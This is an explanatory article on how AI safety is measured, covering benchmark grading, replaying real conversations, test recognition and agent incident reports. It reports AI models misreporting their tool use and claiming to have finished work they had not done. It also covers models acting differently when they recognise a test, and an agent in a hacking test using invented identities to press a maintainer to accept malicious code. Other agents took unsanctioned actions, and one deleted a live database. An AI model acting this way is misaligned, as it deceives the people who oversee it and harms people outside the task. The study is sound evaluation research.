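|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% unsafe answers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | 0.1–1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 1–3% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate | 3–6% | 1.5–3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's rate | Over 6% | Over 3% |

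A system that gives unsafe answers to 0.9% of prompts is graded Very Good against the first reference but only Good against the second. Replacing the reference with safer models would therefore lower grades across the industry, except for systems with the top grade, which has a fixed threshold. To compare grades from different years, a buyer needs to know that both used the same reference, or needs the underlying rates of unsafe answers.

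Relative grades have an advantage over fixed limits when the prompts change. If a new set is harder and every system, including the reference, fails twice as often, most grades stay the same. With a fixed limit of, say, a 1% failure rate, some systems would exceed the limit without having become any less safe.

The judges' mistakes don't cancel out in the same way. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers 0.6% of the time and the reference does so 2% of the time. The system's rate is 0.3 times the reference's, so its grade should be Very Good. If the judges catch every unsafe answer but wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, the reported rates are about 1.6% and 3.0%. The ratio rises to 0.53 and the grade falls to Good. With the same judges, even a perfectly safe system could not be graded Excellent, because about 1% of its answers would be flagged as unsafe.

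Because only unsafe answers affect the grade, a chatbot that refused every prompt would be graded Excellent. A newer industry ranking, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, tests models on legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the index uses a list of risks drawn up by NVIDIA and Microsoft. Both companies develop AI models, so they have a stake in which risks the list includes.

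Some requests are hard to classify as either harmful or legitimate. The data company Scale AI worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale AI keeps the questions private and has tested about 30 models on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models got about 67% right. Even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous answered it in most cases. Whether answering is a failure depends on the question, so a refusal rate alone would be of little use here.

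### The same test in ten languages

AI institutes from several countries have tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. In an exercise led by Singapore, they gave two open models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and language models judged the answers.

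The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the automated judges compared with human reviewers. A difference in scores between two languages may therefore come from the judges rather than the model. The institutes recommended testing the judges' instructions more thoroughly and giving human reviewers clearer guidelines.

They also recommended adapting prompts to local culture instead of only translating them. For example, a request for help stealing American Social Security numbers might describe a realistic crime in English but make little sense in Kenya. Replacing it with a local form of identity theft would make the test more realistic, but the new request might be easier or harder to refuse. Testers then have to decide whether to compare identical requests or equally realistic ones.

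### What official guidance asks of evaluators

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a voluntary draft standard for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks to fit a stated objective, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST invited comments until the end of March, including on which practices are already established and which are only emerging.

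The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes, built on that draft in its guidance for independent evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always score every model the same way. They should use the same prompts and settings only if that suits the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about what that model can do.

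This partly settles the dispute over CAISI's agent program. Using Z.ai's mathematics prompt is legitimate if the aim is to measure GLM-5.2's best performance and CAISI made a similar effort for the other models. CAISI doesn't make clear whether those models received the same prompt, their own prompts or no special prompt.

Evaluators who adjust prompts can end up fitting them to the test questions. The network therefore advises setting aside a few items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and never looking at the last group while tuning. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of items in each group matters more. With 1,000 items, the split would leave at least 200 for the final score. With 30, as in CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests, it would leave six to nine, and even nine refusals out of nine would be compatible with a failure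 rate of up to 28%.

The guidance also asks evaluators to check automated judges against human judgements and to record whether safeguards were on or off. Evaluators should keep full logs and read some of them, because a model can find answers online or tamper with a test instead of solving the task. Different companies can run the same model with different settings, so evaluators should record the provider and investigate scores that differ greatly from published ones.

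These are recommendations, whereas the EU's Code of Practice sets requirements for the developers who sign it. According to the network, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result comes from the model's behaviour and not from a fault in the test, such as a broken tool. It has external validity if its result holds outside the test, and it is reproducible if others can repeat the test and get the same result.

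It can be difficult to make a test internally valid, reproducible and representative of real use at the same time. Keeping the tasks private, as PortBench does, protects internal validity because the tasks stay out of training data, but outsiders can't reproduce the results without them. Using a standard agent program makes a test easier to repeat, but the program may differ from the software people use.

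The network's guidance mainly covers capability tests and leaves out attacks on safeguards, propensity tests and uplift studies. It therefore offers evaluators little help with CAISI's jailbreak tests or with deciding how many malicious requests are enough. NIST has begun to address uplift. In November 2026, it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

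## Whether benchmark scores carry over to deployed systems

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to show that a test result holds outside the test. The obvious check is to compare the result with what the model does for real users, but usually only the company that runs the model can see those conversations. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a gap between how useful the benchmarks were meant to be and how useful they are in practice for deployed systems. Researchers outside the companies have tried to narrow that gap using volunteers' conversations and public data on what people ask. OpenAI has compared forecasts with its own traffic.

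### Weighting refusals by real demand

Yu and colleagues propose a method that needs no private data. It weights test failures by how common that kind of request is in WildChat. Their main table for Claude 3 Haiku swaps the figures for violence and sexual content, so the table below shows their results beside recalculated ones. Each result is the expected number of harmful requests the model answers per million requests of all kinds.

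| Category | Share of WildChat requests | Printed in the main table | Recalculated with the main table's refusal rates | Recalculated with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,530 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,010 | 11,500 |

The last column is probably what Yu and colleagues intended, and their main point still holds after the correction. Whichever refusal rates one uses, Haiku would answer roughly a thousand times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm, although it refuses more than 80% of both. But in the main text they compare hate with violence, and the correction shrinks that gap from more than a hundredfold to less than twentyfold.

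Weighting preserves the ranking of models within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. It can change their ranking on the total, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves rankings. Over these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of test requests on average and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, refuses 83%. After weighting, Opus would answer about 20,000 harmful requests per million and Llama about 13,700, because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests that dominate the total. Whether Llama is safer depends on how much harm an answer in each category does.

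The formula assumes that a model treats real requests like test prompts, which may be wrong for several reasons. Benchmark authors write their requests to break a rule, whereas a real conversation labelled as sexual may be a mild romantic story that the model is right to continue. Real users may also rephrase a request after a refusal. WildChat's users got free access to older models in return for sharing their conversations, so people with something to hide may have stayed away. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this sampling bias and present the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

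They also estimate the financial losses that a model's answers could cause. For copyright, they combine a 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench with guesses about how often people make such requests, how often infringement leads to a lawsuit and how much courts award. They calculate that a platform with 3.65 million queries a year would face a liability of around $10,000. This result depends heavily on the steps after the failure rate. The $31,591 they use for a typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which would be about 13 times higher if awards follow a bell curve on that scale. But they probably overestimate the chance of a lawsuit, because they use the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices, and most infringing chatbot answers probably never lead to a notice.

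### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method, developed at OpenAI. The researchers take a real conversation between a user and an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. An automated grader then checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses it flags is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

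The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, and even those date from after that model's release, because the researchers had improved their software.

For nine categories, they could also compare the forecasts with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, an ordinary safety test made up of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

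| Category | Challenging Prompts failed | Forecast from replays, per 100,000 responses | Rate in real use, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 7.9 | 12.3 |
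| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In most rows, the test percentages are far higher than the rates in real use, as expected for prompts that OpenAI picked because they cause trouble. The zeros are more misleading, because GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts on non-violent wrongdoing but failed in this way about once in 9,000 responses in real use.

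The test gave some idea of which failures were common. For GPT-5.4, the rank correlation between the test results and the real rates is 0.78. For the three earlier models, the published figures give correlations of only 0.39 to 0.58. With nine categories, correlations that low could be due to chance.

A developer may care more about whether a failure will become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where all four models scored 0.0% and the test so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven, so the replays' lead is modest on this evidence.

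Over all 20 categories, the replays were no more accurate than simply assuming that rates would stay the same, which takes much less work. The replays did well when a rate changed a lot. For example, GPT-5.2 had misreported what its tools did in 65 of every 100,000 responses. The replays predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

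Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to their replay software, which didn't fully match the product. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates for several categories differed from those in real use, though they should have been the same. They estimate that if the software had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

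The comparison doesn't test the grader, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the observed rate. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, that error alone would add about 10 cases per 100,000, nearly the whole rate for non-violent wrongdoing. The forecast and the outcome could then agree because the grader made the same mistakes both times.

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough comparison with the weighting method's results. OpenAI's grader found disallowed sexual content in 53 to 110 of every 100,000 responses, depending on the model, while the formula of Yu and colleagues implies 1,150 per 100,000 for Claude 3 Haiku. This gap is a reason not to read the formula's results as real rates. It doesn't refute the formula, because Haiku is an older model from another company and the two definitions of sexual content differ.

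### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can replay public conversations from WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, did this with about 100,000 conversations and five OpenAI models, then checked the results against OpenAI's own traffic. For 95% of the predictions, the error was no more than a factor of about 11. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, those predictions could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but rarely enough to tell two similar models apart. In the paper by Williams and colleagues, WildChat replays correctly predicted the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

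The prediction errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. People in 2023 and 2024 mostly had short chats with models that couldn't do such tasks, and about two thirds of the conversations in the sample contain at most two messages from the user.

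Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four companies, for which they had no real traffic to check against. They used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as making things up, so the match doesn't establish that everyday chats can reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Models also improved over time on both measures, so newer models could lead both rankings for unrelated reasons.

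Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original code and records of past tool responses. When a third model tried to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. The figure was 11.6% when the imitating model didn't have the code and records. They tested this on OpenAI employees' coding work, so they don't know whether the method would work as well for customers.

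### Advice that is unsafe for one person

OpenAI's 20 categories include self-harm and delusional beliefs but not ordinary medical advice, which people often ask for. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of the responses. In each country, between 21% and 26% of the health conversations contained at least one response it rated high-risk.

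Gemini then rated the responses again with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice was among the safest topics when the ratings were based only on the conversation, and among the riskiest when they also took into account the user's medical conditions. Fasting, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A benchmark made of isolated questions can't detect this kind of failure.

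Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also report that the high-risk share rose with each new model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but this is limited evidence that newer models are riskier. They scored each conversation by its worst response, so a longer conversation had more chances to count as high-risk. People may also have asked newer models longer or more difficult questions. The donors were online workers who agreed to share their histories, and no clinician checked Gemini's ratings. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that Gemini had rated high-risk and found a specific fault in each, but that check can't reveal risky responses that Gemini missed.

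Conversation length matters even more when the user keeps pushing for an unsafe response. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models, which responded safely to the first message 85–100% of the time. Under persistent pressure, the rate fell as low as 15%. A benchmark that tested only the first message would have rated all three models fairly safe. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting average behaviour in ordinary traffic, where few users push that hard.

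### Models that recognise a test

A score can also fail to carry over because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from ordinary evaluations as evaluations, and gave the same label to 5.4% of the real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to account for most of its answers.

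A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 1.2–26.8% of tests of alignment (whether a model pursues its users' and developers' aims) and in 0.018% of real conversations. The replayed conversations were much closer to real use on both measures, which is one of the best arguments for the method.

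Suppose a model gives harmful help on 2% of the risky requests it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test items as tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate is about 0.5% in the test and 1.9% in use. A second model that differs only in recognising half the test items would fail 1.25% of them. It would look more than twice as dangerous as the first, although both would have the same 1.9% failure rate in use.

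Correcting a score in this way requires knowing how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and that seems to vary. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that evaluation awareness, which others had assumed was a single trait, is at least three weakly related ones. Of 15 correlations between different ways of measuring awareness, only one was statistically significant. Evidence that a model rarely mentions being tested therefore doesn't establish that it behaves the same way in tests and in use.

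### Agents under test on the live internet

In the example above, recognising a test makes a model look safer, but a model that mistakes a real situation for an exercise could do real damage. That possibility arose in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

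In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. According to Scientific American, AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent persistently behaving in a potentially deceptive way against a real person without specific instructions. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent treated the situation as fictional.

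The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of their sandbox to get online. Most of the 40 agent benchmarks in the audit described earlier keep agents from affecting the outside world. An agent in one of those tests has no real maintainer to deceive. If the designers didn't include a simulated one, the agent will either solve the challenge or fail, and the score won't reflect what it might have done with more freedom. Benchmarks also usually treat each run as separate, but one of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

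Agents overstepped in 10 of the 122 runs, but that rate can't be assumed to apply elsewhere. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap is weak evidence of a large difference between the models, because most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort. Agents in that effort built on each other's work, so their runs weren't independent trials. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The public can't use either model in the configuration that the institute tested.

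Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) places these runs in a growing series of disclosures about models that acted against outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Together, the disclosures are strong evidence that sandboxed tests had left out an important kind of behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how often it happens in ordinary use, where AISI has seen no clear sign of it.

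### What incident reports leave out

AISI at least knows how many runs it did, but most incident reports describe a failure and don't include the number of sessions without one. If one company's agent causes 20 reported accidents in 10 million sessions and a rival's causes 5 in 1 million, the first has four times as many reports but less than half the accident rate. A reader who saw only the reports would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first agent has accidents more often.

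The number of reports also depends on monitoring and disclosure, so a company that watches its agents closely and publishes what it finds will seem to have more accidents than one that does neither. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar cases it may have missed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches users' responses to a model for signs of unexpected failures. This can reveal problems that no test designer thought of, but will tend to miss the ones users don't notice.

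Reports can also be wrong about what happened. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents and checked them against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 and found that the sources contradicted two. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

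Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline to see whether the reported cause could produce the harm. In one 2025 incident, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, which it had access to during development work. The researchers built one version of the task in which running the software's tests would erase the live data, and a control in which the tests used a temporary database. Current models erased the data in about half the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 control sessions.

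Across all the rebuilt incidents, agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18–33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. This is good evidence that the hazards named in the reports can cause the harm. These percentages aren't accident rates, because the researchers put the hazard into every session and nobody knows how often agents meet one in real work. The researchers also repaired and reran replications that had failed at first, which probably helps explain why they reproduced the harm in 89% of cases.

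The incidents suggest that benchmarks should include more situations without an attacker. In 62 of the 72 cases with real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent did what the task asked but overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database. By contrast, in 26 of the 40 agent benchmarks in the earlier audit, the pressure to act unsafely comes from a user, malicious material or other agents. The 62 cases may overstate how common accidents are, since the owner of a deleted database is sure to notice, while the victim of a successful attack may not. But in the rebuilt incidents, all five models caused more harm when there was no attacker than when there were hidden malicious instructions.

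Developers can rerun the rebuilt incidents on each new model, so the collection works as a benchmark based on real failures. The original reports were never comparable between models, but the benchmark scores would be, because every model would face the same hazard and the same control. The collection would still contain only accidents that somebody noticed, reported and described well enough to rebuild.
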